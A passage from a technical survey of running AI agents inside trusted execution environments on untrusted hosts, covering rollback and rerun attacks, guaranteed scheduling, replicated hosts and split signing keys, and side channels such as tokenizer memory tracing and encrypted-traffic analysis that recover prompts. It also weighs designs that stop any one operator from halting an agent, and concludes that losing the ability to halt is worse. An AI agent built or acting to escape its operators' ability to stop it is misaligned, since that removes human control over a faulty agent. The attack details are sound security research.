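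A counter on another machine also gives the host a way to stop the agent, since messages to the counter service pass through the host's network. If the agent waits for the service to answer before buying anything, the host can stop its work by cutting the connection. If it carries on without an answer, the host can roll the agent back.

Reserving money in advance is a compromise. The agent records 250 dollars as spent, gets the counter service's confirmation, and only then starts buying. It can spend up to 250 dollars without contacting the service again. If it restarts, it treats the whole 250 as spent, so the host gains nothing by restoring an old record. However, every crash can waste up to 250 dollars of the limit, and four badly timed crashes could use it up before the agent has bought anything. A smaller reservation wastes less but makes the agent depend on the connection more often.

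### Running a decision again until it suits the host

Even if no money is spent twice, the host can profit from reruns. Suppose the agent compares three similar printers and picks shop C's in only 5 per cent of runs. The host lets it decide and watches which shop it contacts to place the order. If the shop is A or B, the host drops the message, restarts the agent from the same record and lets it decide again. The probability that at least one of n runs favours the host is

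1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, for 20 reruns and 90 per cent for 45. At a minute per run, 20 reruns take 20 minutes, and the user sees only a slow agent and one properly signed order to shop C.

Wu and colleagues call this "retry amplification". The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so it overstates what the host gains from retrying if the model nearly always gives the same answer. But the assumption is not unreasonable, because in two-thirds of their test runs, at least one of three repeats took a different path that mattered to the outcome.

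A counter helps only if the agent saves its choice and raises the counter before it sends any message that could reveal the shop. A restart then continues with the saved choice. Parno and colleagues noticed a remaining gap when they considered and rejected a similar two-step scheme. Before the choice becomes final, the host can observe how long the program took and how large its encrypted record is. If shop C's product page is much longer than the others, the record's size may identify the choice, and the host can crash the agent before the counter goes up. Giving every record the same size and every decision the same duration would hide the difference. The host would then gain nothing by crashing the agent, because the next run would be no more likely to favour shop C.

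The agent can also count its attempts. It raises the counter before the model starts to decide, and it stops and alerts the user after three unfinished attempts. This cuts the host's chance from 64 per cent to 14 per cent, even if the host can identify every choice. Accidental crashes also use up attempts, but if a server crashes during 2 per cent of decisions, three crashes in a row will interrupt only about one decision in 125,000.

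## What can restore progress when a host refuses?

The defences against reruns stop the agent whenever a counter, a record or a confirmation is missing. This protects the user's money but also keeps the agent from buying a printer, and a host that wants the purchase to fail can trigger the defences. To restore progress, a designer has to take some control of the processor away from the host, give the work to other hosts as well, or ensure that a refusal costs the host money or does the user little harm.

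### Taking the schedule away from the operating system

Most research on guaranteed running time concerns small devices. Aion, a design by Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021) for the simple processors in sensors and industrial controllers, runs the scheduler in an enclave, so hostile software elsewhere on the device can't decide which program runs next. The scheduler can interrupt any program, and programs can delay interruption only for a limited time, so none can keep the processor indefinitely. This lets a limited number of protected programs meet strict deadlines even if an attacker can run any code on the device.

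In Aion, the hardware enforces confidentiality and integrity, and only availability depends on the scheduler. A bug in the scheduler might therefore stop a protected program, but it shouldn't expose the program's data. *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution* (Alder, 2023) describes the work as a first step towards using TEEs in safety-critical devices that must meet deadlines.

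*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to Arm TrustZone and tested it on a real drone. *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) lists the hardware this approach needs: a secure timer, isolation of devices and other resources, and a trusted count of physical time. RT-TEE also checks commands to devices, because guaranteeing processor time isn't enough. An attacker who cannot stop a flight controller might lower the processor's clock speed so that the controller can't finish its work in time. In one test, this took a drone more than 3 metres off its path. RT-TEE blocks such a change while critical tasks are running.

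A program with guaranteed running time still needs files and a network, and if it asks the ordinary operating system for them in the usual way, it has to wait for an answer. Habeeb, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ringmaster*, remove that wait:

1. A small trusted operating system, of about 28,000 lines, controls a timer that Linux cannot switch off.
2. When the timer fires, the processor leaves Linux and the trusted system chooses what runs next. Each enclave has a budget of processor time that renews at fixed intervals, and Linux has a budget too.
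3. An enclave that wants a file or a network message writes a request into a queue in memory that it shares with Linux, then carries on working.
4. The enclave checks for an answer later. If Linux never provides one, the enclave continues without it.

Habeeb and colleagues define the guarantee as a game in which an enclave must send a valid command to a device within a time T. Linux holds the preferred command and may withhold it, but the enclave has its own fallback command. Because checking and sending a command takes at most T/2, the enclave can wait for Linux until T/2 and still have time to send one of the two commands.

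In a drone test of Ringmaster, the route planner ran in an enclave on a Raspberry Pi, and the trusted system controlled the obstacle sensor and the connection to the autopilot. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux program instead, killing it in flight made the drone fail an obstacle test. With Ringmaster, the team killed the enclave's helper process, used up the machine's resources and finally crashed Linux, and the drone still avoided the obstacle. File reads were about 1 per cent slower than in an ordinary program, file writes were about 3 per cent slower, and network traffic was just as fast. The enclave had a processor core to itself during these speed measurements, so they don't show how quickly an enclave responds during an attack.

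*Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2022) describes a phone design that avoids sharing a processor. The phone runs an operating system called OctopOS. Sensitive programs run on small processors with their own memory, and each device, such as the screen or the network card, also has its own processor. These parts communicate through hardware mailboxes. A resource manager can lend a mailbox to a program for a fixed time and cannot take it back early. A circuit called a reset guard stops the manager from restarting either side during the loan.

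Hardware can enforce this guarantee because it is narrower than liveness. Yao and colleagues used an automatic checker to prove that the program never loses access before the loan expires, which is a safety property. But the resource manager doesn't have to grant the next loan. One of their example programs controls an insulin pump and has to run at fixed intervals, so it still depends on the resource manager to keep granting loans.

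Yao and colleagues' prototype, built on slow programmable hardware, took 2.37 seconds to read a one-megabyte file, compute its fingerprint and send the result. A conventional system with a faster processor took 0.23 seconds. They estimate that the extra circuits would add 1 to 2 per cent to a modern phone chip. While one program held the storage, ordinary software could not use it for 2.58 seconds.

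*TETD* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) promises availability against an attacker who has taken over a virtual machine's operating system, not against the host. It protects a small security program inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The hypervisor isolates the program's memory and virtual processor from the rest of the machine, and can pause everything else while the program runs. The highest slowdown in the benchmarks was 6.8 per cent. The purchasing agent's user could use such a program to investigate a break-in, but it depends on an honest hypervisor, so it could not make an unwilling host run the agent.

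| System | Who may be hostile | What it guarantees | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aion | The device's other software | Running time within a deadline | Messages over the network |
| RT-TEE | The ordinary operating system | Running time and use of critical devices | Messages over the network |
| Ringmaster | Linux | Running time and use of critical devices | Files and messages that pass through Linux |
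| OctopOS | Other programs and the resource manager | Uninterrupted use for the length of a loan | Getting the next loan |
| TETD | The virtual machine's own operating system | Running time, if the hypervisor cooperates | Everything, if it does not |

### Where guaranteed running time ends

A drone benefits from these designs because its sensors and motors are attached to it, but the purchasing agent has to reach its bank over a network that other people control.

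*End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which protected sensors in a farm field detect flooding and send a message to a protected controller, which closes the water tap. An attacker cannot fake a flood, because the controller accepts only messages that trace back to genuine sensor readings, but can keep the water running by blocking the message. Scopelliti and colleagues therefore claim no general guarantee of availability. Guaranteed scheduling would let every sensor detect the flood and send its warning on time, but the warning still would not arrive if the network were down.

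The guarantee also depends on who has physical access to the machine. Ringmaster and OctopOS defend against malicious software on a user's own phone or drone. Both exclude physical attacks, so neither protects an agent from an owner who unplugs the machine. The purchasing agent runs on a stranger's server, where the likely adversary has physical access.

### Several independent hosts

If no single host can guarantee progress, the user can run copies of the agent with several. Suppose that each host serves the agent when needed with probability 0.99, and that failures are independent. The probability that at least one of three hosts serves is

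1 − (1 − 0.99)³ = 0.999999

so the chance of finding no working copy falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. However, each full copy holds the payment key. If each host leaks its copy's secrets with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one of the three leaks is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³ = 0.0297

or 2.97 per cent. The user has made an outage ten thousand times less likely and a leak about three times more likely.

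Three copies of an agent asked to buy a printer might each buy one. Replicated services usually avoid this by having a majority of the copies agree on each step before any of them acts on it. The *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) takes this approach for services that several organisations run together in TEEs. Requiring a majority reduces availability somewhat, because two of the three hosts have to be working instead of one.

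### Splitting the signing key

If two hosts have to agree anyway, neither needs the whole key. Adi Shamir's method from 1979, in *How to Share a Secret*, hides the key k in a straight line:

f(x) = k + ax

where a is random and all arithmetic is done modulo a large prime number. The three hosts receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two of these points determine the line, and so the key. For example, k = 2f(1) − f(2). If k is 42 and a is 10, the shares are 52, 62 and 72, and 2 × 52 − 62 gives 42 again. One share alone reveals nothing, because every possible key fits it with some value of a.

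Putting the key back together on one machine would expose it there. With threshold signatures, each host instead uses its share to produce part of a signature, and two parts combine into an ordinary signature that the bank can check. The probability that at least two of the three hosts are available is

3 × 0.99² × 0.01 + 0.99³ = 0.999702

and the probability that at least two leak their shares, which is what it takes to expose the key, is

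3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or 0.0298 per cent. Compared with a single host, this arrangement is better on both counts. The table adds two other ways to split the key. Its last column assumes that every host also runs a full copy of the agent.

| Arrangement | Key can be used | Key exposed | Working context exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Three full copies, any one signs | 99.9999 per cent | 2.97 per cent | 2.97 per cent |
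| Split key, any two of three | 99.9702 per cent | 0.0298 per cent | 2.97 per cent |
| Split key, all three | 97.03 per cent | 0.0001 per cent | 2.97 per cent |
| Split key, any three of five | 99.9990 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 4.90 per cent |

The last column does not improve because splitting the agent's key does not split its working context. A host can sign with a share of the key without ever seeing the whole key, but a language model has to read the conversation, the user's instructions and the shops' replies in full to choose a printer. Every copy that makes the choice therefore holds all of them, and a leak from one copy is enough to expose everything the user told the agent. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays split between machines, but for a large model this is far slower than ordinary computation.

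The user can reduce this exposure by running one full agent and giving the other two hosts only a small program that checks and signs orders. A leak from either signer then reveals the orders but not the conversation. But if the host with the full agent refuses, the user has to send the context to another host, which brings back the delay and adds a second machine that might leak. The signers also have to check each order, because otherwise whoever controls the full agent can spend the money without learning the key. They can check the price against the limit, but they may be unable to tell whether the agent chose the printer for a good reason.

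Having three full agents choose independently and comparing their answers would be a stronger check, but language models often disagree even when nothing is wrong. If the copies split between A and B, the user's purchase is delayed until some rule decides between them. It is easier to have one copy propose an order and the others judge whether it is acceptable.

### Hosts that fail together

All of these figures assume that hosts fail independently. Hosts at three companies that use the same processor and firmware do not fail independently, because someone who finds a flaw in the firmware may be able to exploit it at all three.

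A small shared risk undoes much of the benefit. Suppose each host still leaks with probability 1 per cent, but 0.1 percentage points of that come from a flaw that exposes all three hosts at once. The probability that an attacker gets two shares rises from 0.03 to about 0.12 per cent. The shared flaw accounts for most of that, so adding hosts of the same kind can hardly reduce it.

Availability suffers more. If a tenth of each host's 1 per cent downtime comes from something they share, such as a network provider or a faulty update, three full copies can no longer reach 99.9999 per cent availability. All three are down together at least 0.1 per cent of the time, a thousand times more often than the simple formula predicts.

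Using AMD hardware at one host, Intel at another and Arm at a third removes some shared flaws, but not those in the agent's own code or in the one bank that all the copies use. The developer also has to maintain three builds and check three kinds of attestation. Even with different hardware, the hosts can refuse for the same reason. An average figure like 0.99 describes accidental failures. If shop C pays all three hosts to block its rivals, or a court orders all three to stop the agent, their refusals are not independent.

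### Deposits and deadlines

A host that refuses for profit may change its mind if refusal costs more than it earns. Suppose shop C offers the host 100 dollars to block a purchase from A. If the host forfeits a 150-dollar deposit when the agent misses its deadline, accepting the offer leaves it 50 dollars worse off. An honest host that misses 1 per cent of deadlines by accident also loses an average of 1.50 dollars per purchase, and will add at least that much to its price.

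It is hard to prove who failed when a user says the host ignored a request and the host says none arrived. A public ledger, such as Bitcoin's or Ethereum's, can settle the dispute because anyone can see whether a request appeared there and whether an answer followed in time.

Das, Eckey and colleagues (2019), in *FastKitten*, use Bitcoin in this way. Several people agree on a program, such as a poker game, and an operator runs it in a TEE. The protocol works roughly as follows:

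1. The players and the operator lock up deposits on the ledger.
2. The players send encrypted moves to the TEE, and the game continues without using the ledger.
3. If a player falls silent, the operator posts a public challenge. A player who still does not answer in time loses money.
4. If the operator falls silent, a payment prepared in advance becomes valid after a deadline. It returns the players' deposits and compensates them from the operator's.

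FastKitten protects players' stakes if the operator stops the game and makes stopping cost the operator money, but it doesn't force the operator to finish. This works well when only money is at stake. The purchasing agent's user gets 150 dollars but no printer, which may be a poor exchange if the office needs to print something that day. A deposit also fails to deter a host that stands to gain more than the deposit. The host of the trading agent could gain 500 dollars by holding a single order for 1,000 shares, and more by holding a larger one.

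*POSE* (Frassetto, Jauernig and colleagues, 2023) replaces a silent host instead of fining it. Each host in a group has a copy of the program in a TEE. One host runs it and sends every update to the others. A user who gets no answer posts the request on the ledger. If the host doesn't respond by the deadline, the ledger's rules remove it and another member of the group takes over. No one has to lock up a large deposit, and the program continues as long as one member of the group responds.

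A larger group makes that assumption safer. If half of a large population of hosts would refuse, and the protocol picks 10 at random, the chance that all 10 refuse is 1 in 1,024. But each of those 10 hosts holds a copy of the program's data. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 9.6 per cent.

Both designs also need the ledger to accept messages within a known time, and the user must be able to reach it without going through the host. Bitcoin adds a new batch of transactions about every 10 minutes, so a deadline has to allow for at least several batches. That delay is acceptable for a printer but too long for an order that expires after 36 seconds. The program inside the TEE normally reads the ledger through its own host, so it needs a way to recognise a false or outdated copy. Otherwise, the host could make it act as if a deadline had passed.

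### Fair exchange needs clocks

Deposits compensate a party whose partner quits a joint computation. A stronger goal is to ensure that no one gains by quitting. Cryptographers call a joint computation fair if either every party gets the result or none does. For example, two companies might want their agents to compare secret bids without either side being able to see the outcome and then stop the other from seeing it.

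Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, examine when TEEs can provide this:

- If the TEEs have no trusted clocks, fairness is impossible for computations in general.
- If both parties have a TEE with a trusted clock, two-party computation can be fair.
- If only one party has such a TEE, fairness is again impossible in general.

A TEE without a clock acts only when its host delivers a message. Once one company's TEE has released the result, that company can stop delivering messages, leaving the other company's TEE waiting forever. A clock lets a TEE release the result without receiving a message.

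In the fair protocol, the two TEEs first exchange their secret inputs over an encrypted connection, so that each can compute the result. Each then sets a timer and will give the result to its own company when the timer runs out. The initial wait is so long that neither company would want to rely on it. The TEEs then take turns halving their timers. Starting from 1,024 days, 27 halvings bring each timer below one second. If company A cuts the connection when its timer stands at 8 days and company B's at 16, A gets the result after 8 days and B after 16, without further help from A. The protocol is fair in the sense that the honest company waits at most about twice as long as the dishonest one, though they may not get the result at the same moment.

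B gets its result because it controls its own machine and keeps it running. The purchasing agent's user may have no suitable TEE on her laptop, and the agent's TEE belongs to the host she distrusts, who can switch it off before any timer expires. The result of Pass, Shi and Tramèr protects two machine owners from each other, but it gives little help to a user whose agent runs on someone else's machine.

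### Safe defaults

Some refusals do no harm if the rest of the system is designed to handle missing messages. On the farm, the tap stays open unless the controller receives a flood warning. The designer could instead have the tap close unless the controller regularly receives a genuine message that the field is dry enough. An attacker who blocks the messages could then dry out the crop but not flood it. Whether this is better depends on how quickly each kind of damage happens and whether someone would notice in time.

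Stopping isn't always safe. A drone that shuts down when its instructions stop arriving will crash, so Ringmaster's enclave keeps steering the drone with the information it has. Stopping an insulin pump prevents it from delivering an overdose, but going too long without insulin is also dangerous. A sensible default would change over time, perhaps pausing the pump at first and then sounding an alarm.

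A default also gives the host a choice. If the agent's decision is worth G to the host and the default is worth H, a host that can silence the agent at will gets whichever is larger:

host's gain = max(G, H)

Suppose that, as a precaution against crashes, the user's company automatically orders a printer from shop C if the agent has not bought one by Friday. A host that favours C can then win every sale for it by blocking the agent until the deadline. The host gains less from blocking the agent if the default is to ask an employee to choose. For payments, the safest default is usually to pay nothing and have someone other than the host, such as the bank, notify the user.

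### Should anyone be able to stop the agent alone?

Guaranteed schedules, extra hosts and replacement protocols all make it harder for one operator to stop an agent, and people disagree about whether that is desirable.

A host's interests may conflict with those of the agent's owner. The host may compete with the owner, take money from a shop or profit from a delayed order. Contracts and courts deal with many such conflicts, but they work badly when a deliberate refusal looks exactly like a broken cable. A host that can stop an agent can also influence what it chooses, as the host did when it blocked two printer quotes. Anyone who wants an agent to have what Grigor and colleagues call host-independent autonomy therefore has a reason to limit any single host's power to stop it.

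Opponents worry about the agent's own faults. An agent that passes attestation may still be badly written, or a hostile web page may mislead it. Running copies on extra hosts offers little protection, because the copies share the same code and usually the same model, and may all accept the same false instruction. Developers cannot write automatic stopping rules for every fault, because nobody can list them all in advance. The host may also be the first to learn that something is wrong, for example when other companies complain about the agent's traffic, and it can do little except cut the agent off.

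Splitting a signing key among hosts forces a tradeoff between preventing theft and preventing refusal. If signing an order takes k of n hosts, any k hosts acting together can misuse the key, and any n − k + 1 can stop the agent from signing. These two numbers add up to n + 1. With three hosts and k = 1, any one host can misuse the key, but it takes all three to stop the agent from signing. Setting k = 3 reverses these numbers. A designer can raise both numbers only by adding hosts, each of which may leak the agent's context.

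Much of the disagreement disappears if someone other than the host can stop the agent. The purchasing agent's user can cancel its credential at the bank, even if every host wants the agent to continue. A host's refusal then matters less as a safeguard, so it is reasonable to make refusal harder. But a bank can block only payments. An agent that sends abusive messages or attacks other computers needs no payment credential, and only those who run its hardware or carry its network traffic can stop it. They are also the only ones who can stop an agent that controls money on a ledger where access can't be cancelled, or one whose owner has died, lost interest or intended the harm.

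In those cases a system cannot guarantee both progress and the ability to halt, and losing the ability to halt seems worse. If a host wrongly stops the purchasing agent, the printer arrives late and the user moves to another host, but a faulty agent that nobody can stop keeps doing damage for as long as it has money and a machine to run on. Anyone who proposes taking the power to stop agents away from hosts should therefore first show that somebody else can stop them quickly. In an insulin pump, guaranteed scheduling takes control from malicious software, and the patient who owns the pump can still take it off, so the guarantee is less troubling than it looks.

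## What can the host learn while the memory stays encrypted?

An operator deciding whether to stop an agent, or which of its messages to block, would like to know what the agent is doing. The operator cannot read the agent's memory, but it can learn a good deal from how the agent uses the memory, processor time and network that the operator supplies. Security researchers call these indirect sources side channels.

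### A lookup that depends on a secret

Suppose an agent manages a patient's prescriptions. Its program has a table of 256 medicines, numbered 0 to 255, with a 64-byte record for each. To find the record for medicine c, the program reads memory at

address = start of the table + 64 × c

A host allocates memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, so the table fills four pages. If c is 150, the program reads from the third page, which holds records 128 to 191. A host that knows only which page the program touched can narrow the 256 medicines down to 64, and one that knows which 64-byte piece it touched can identify the medicine. Encrypting the records doesn't prevent this, because the host needs only the address.

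The host can withhold memory pages, as it would to freeze an agent, but restore each one when the program tries to use it. Each attempt causes a page fault, which reveals to the host which page the program needs. Xu, Cui and Peinado described this in 2015 as a controlled-channel attack on SGX enclaves. Wang, Chen and colleagues later warned in *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* that most proposed defences concentrated on page faults and neglected other ways of watching an enclave's memory use.

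The host can get finer detail from the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data in 64-byte pieces called lines. The host's software shares these caches with the agent, so the host can time memory accesses to tell which lines the agent has just used.

Frequent interruption makes both methods more precise. SGX-Step, a research tool from 2017, uses a timer to interrupt an enclave after every instruction or so. The host can then check the cache after each step, or count the instructions between two page faults to tell which branch of a program ran. These interruptions let the host observe the program without changing its results, unlike the injected interrupts that do change them.

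Intel's TDX includes a defence against single-stepping, which researchers have broken twice. *TDXdown* defeated the first version in 2024, and Intel then changed the defence. *TDXploit* (2025) used a second virtual machine under the attacker's control to predict how the new version would behave, which allowed single-stepping with over 99.99 per cent accuracy. Each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, a delay that an agent with a time limit on its own work would notice.

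These methods can also threaten an agent's signing key. *Telescope* used a performance counter, which counts events inside the processor, to watch a TDX guest from the other half of a shared processor core. It recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key with an average error of less than one bit.

### TDXRay

The most direct evidence about language models comes from *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). *TDXRay* examines what a host can still observe under Intel TDX, where the hypervisor has no direct access to a guest's page tables. The attacker controls the hypervisor and uses only software. The guests were unmodified Linux virtual machines on three recent generations of Intel Xeon server processors.

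The team found four signals that reveal which memory a guest is using:

| Signal | What the host observes | Precision | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Which blocked page the guest tries to use | 4 kilobytes or 2 megabytes | Interrupts the guest |
| Load+Probe | How long the host's own read of a guest address takes | 64 bytes | Timing can be noisy |
| TSX-Probe | Whether a special type of memory operation fails | 64 bytes | Works only from the guest's own processor core |
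| MWAIT-Probe | Whether a sleeping processor wakes when the guest uses an address | 64 bytes | Unrelated interrupts also wake it |

SEPTrace uses the commands Intel gives hypervisors for rearranging memory or moving a guest to another server. Load+Probe works because the host's read of a line of memory conflicts with the guest's cached copy. The host gets no data back, but the read takes longer if the guest has used that line, and longer still if the guest has written to it.

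The team measured precision by attacking an implementation of the AES encryption standard that uses lookup tables. The encryption library OpenSSL still includes this code but disables it by default because it is known to leak. The paper's abstract describes recovering the secret key, but the test recovered only part of the key's first byte, which is the usual benchmark for comparing cache attacks. TSX-Probe succeeded in all 1,000 attempts and took 89 milliseconds on average. Load+Probe with an ordinary timer succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time and took 1.84 seconds.

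The second target was a language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into short pieces called tokens and looks up a number for each. The lookup works like the medicine table but on a larger scale. Llama 3.2's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the open-source program llama.cpp spreads them over 2,175 pages. A host that can see which entries the tokenizer visits can recover the text. A confidential GPU does not prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. The attacker needs the vocabulary, which is usually public even if the model's weights are secret.

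The host first has to find where the vocabulary lies in the guest's memory. This took about six hours, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. After that, the host needs to watch the guest process each prompt only once. The team tested 500 one-sentence questions and 500 fictitious customer profiles on two small models:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original question | 91.5 per cent | 94.2 per cent |
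| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2 per cent | 93.6 per cent |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| Average time to tokenize a question while watched | 62 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |

The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of single-character corrections needed to the length of the longer text. For the questions, another language model first removed intermediate fragments that the tokenizer had looked up. The profiles were not cleaned this way, and a card number counted only if it appeared exactly. A user would hardly notice the slowdown.

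The test conditions favoured the attacker. Each guest had one virtual processor and ran a program built for the test, and the accuracy figures hold only if the host has already located the vocabulary. A busy server that tokenizes many customers' prompts at once might be harder to track. Still, the attack worked without the guest's cooperation and without breaking its encryption.

An agent is more exposed than a chatbot because everything its model reads, including web pages, shops' replies and notes from its own memory, passes through the tokenizer. This is another reason to keep payment credentials in ordinary code and never show them to the model. The model's answers may leak too, which Hornetz and colleagues expected but did not test. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) has since reconstructed outputs, including those of the popular agent OpenClaw, from cache traces of models running on local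 machines.

### Whose problem is it?

Neither Intel nor AMD regards TDXRay as a flaw in its products. Intel's April 2026 security announcement, *TDXRay*, attributes the leak to "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware and says that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's guidelines. Intel's *Submitted Research* lists the paper among findings that revealed no new vulnerabilities and require no further mitigations.

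AMD took a similar position in May in *TDXRay* (2026), classing the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues designed their tools for Intel's hardware and did not test AMD's. But they point out that AMD's threat model also excludes a hypervisor that monitors page accesses, so the general problem exists on AMD's hardware too.

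The paper objects to these exclusions as "shifting the burden to application developers" who lack practical tools to measure leaks, let alone fix them. The objection seems fair, because the vendors' advice suits specialists who write short pieces of encryption code. An agent's developer typically uses somebody else's tokenizer, database and web software, any of which may contain lookups that depend on secrets. The vendors are right that TDXRay does not break a promise they made, but a customer who is told that the cloud operator cannot see their data may not realise how narrow the promise is.

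### Hiding the lookups

Constant-time code runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. To look up a medicine, the program would read all 256 records and use arithmetic to select the right one, with no branch that depends on c. The host would see the same 256 reads every time. This is fast enough for a small table, but reading all 128,256 entries of a vocabulary for every token would be very slow.

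Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the access pattern with fewer reads. A simple version works like this for the medicine table:

1. The program secretly shuffles the 256 records together with 16 dummy records.
2. To look up a medicine, it first scans a short list of the records it has used since the shuffle.
3. If the medicine is not on the list, the program reads it from its shuffled position and adds it to the list. If it is on the list, the program reads an unused dummy instead.
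4. After 16 lookups, it shuffles everything again.

The host sees a scan of the whole list and one read from a random position that the program has not used since the last shuffle. The host therefore cannot tell whether the patient asked about the same medicine twice.

Hornetz and colleagues measured a different oblivious table, which was 53 to 369 times slower than an ordinary one. They consider this acceptable because each lookup still takes only microseconds. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*. In their tests, a well-tuned version of the usual tree-based ORAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the model's first word. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host cannot observe its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower. The two teams were probably thinking of prompts of different lengths. At 5 microseconds a token, the delay is a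 tenth of a millisecond for a 20-token question but half a second for an agent's 100,000-token context.

OTRO uses the shuffling method above. Because a vocabulary never changes, it can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle used ones in the background. It also tokenizes the next part of a prompt while the GPU processes the previous part. On a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100, three of the four models tested produced their first word as quickly as without protection, given prompts of the length real services handle. The host can still see how long the prompt is.

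OTRO protects only the tokenizer. If the code for booking an appointment and the code for ordering a medicine lie on different memory pages, page faults can still reveal which one the agent ran. Forough and colleagues include side-channel resistance among nine security goals for agents and list leakage during text generation as an open problem.

Hornetz and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, having the guest monitor its own performance counters, because their tracing causes unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. An agent that detected tracing could refuse to handle anything sensitive, but that would give the host another way to stop its work. Restarting the tokenizer often would move its vocabulary, but this would help less than the six-hour search suggests, because the team describes a method that needs about 120 trial prompts instead of 4,000.

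### What a streamed reply gives away

Some information leaks without any access to the processor. A chatbot usually streams its reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the contents but not the size, because

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

An observer can therefore estimate the length of each token. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by guessing several tokens ahead, also makes the timing and size of messages depend on the text.

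If the model runs in the same CVM as the agent, their exchanges never reach the network, but the agent's streamed replies to its user do. If another company hosts the model, the agent's host carries every prompt and reply between the agent and the model.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to the model under test 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, holding out a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

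The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that for 17 models, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms.

That projection needs caution. The share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic is

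precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × false alarm rate)

where recall is the share of relevant conversations that the observer finds. At 20 per cent recall, one false alarm in 50,000 unrelated conversations would cut precision to 50 per cent. The experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, too few to rule out such a rate. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. On the other hand, more training data improved the attack, and they tested only single questions, whereas a real observer could follow a whole conversation.

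OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences before the paper appeared, and other providers declined or did not respond. The following year, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and which of six types of question was asked with 76.7 per cent accuracy.

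### A clinic, a pharmacy and an insurer

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked together on tasks such as fixing software or analysing contracts. Using only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, the classifier identified which of ten types of task a team was working on with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy. Traffic from one agent was enough to detect the task. The setting was easier than the open internet, because the model ran locally and the classifier only had to choose among ten known types of task.

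Agents leave such patterns because they repeat similar steps as they work. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for auditing agents' behaviour, divides the work into units in which the agent consults its model, calls a tool and analyses the result. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that uses encrypted traffic to identify which agent a person is using. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, is 0.866 out of 1.

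A company can use the same analysis to find unauthorised agents on its network. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that the analysis needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that it gives only probable answers. A hostile host already has the recording point and knows which customer's virtual machine sent each message.

The host also sees the destinations, which can reveal a task even if the sizes do not. Suppose the health agent contacts a cancer clinic at 10:02, a pharmacy at 10:09 and an insurer at 10:15. Each contact alone has many possible explanations, but the sequence suggests an appointment, a prescription and a claim. If the agent then contacts the clinic again, followed by the insurer, the insurer may have questioned the claim. Contact with the pharmacy every four weeks suggests long-term treatment.

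Some invented numbers show how much the sequence adds. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's users are starting treatment. All of them contact the clinic, and so do 5 per cent of the other users, perhaps about a job or a relative. The probability that a user who contacts the clinic is starting treatment is

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29 per cent

Now suppose that half the patients starting treatment produce the full sequence within an hour, compared with one in a thousand of the others. For a user whose agent produces it, the probability is

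(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 91 per cent

The host has learned something close to a diagnosis without decrypting a single message.

*Whisper Leak* and the study by Pouryousef and colleagues both assume an observer who only listens, but a host can also delay messages and watch how the agent responds. If it holds the clinic's reply for ten minutes and the agent contacts the pharmacy ten minutes later than usual, the contact with the pharmacy probably depended on the clinic's reply.

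### Padding, batching and relays

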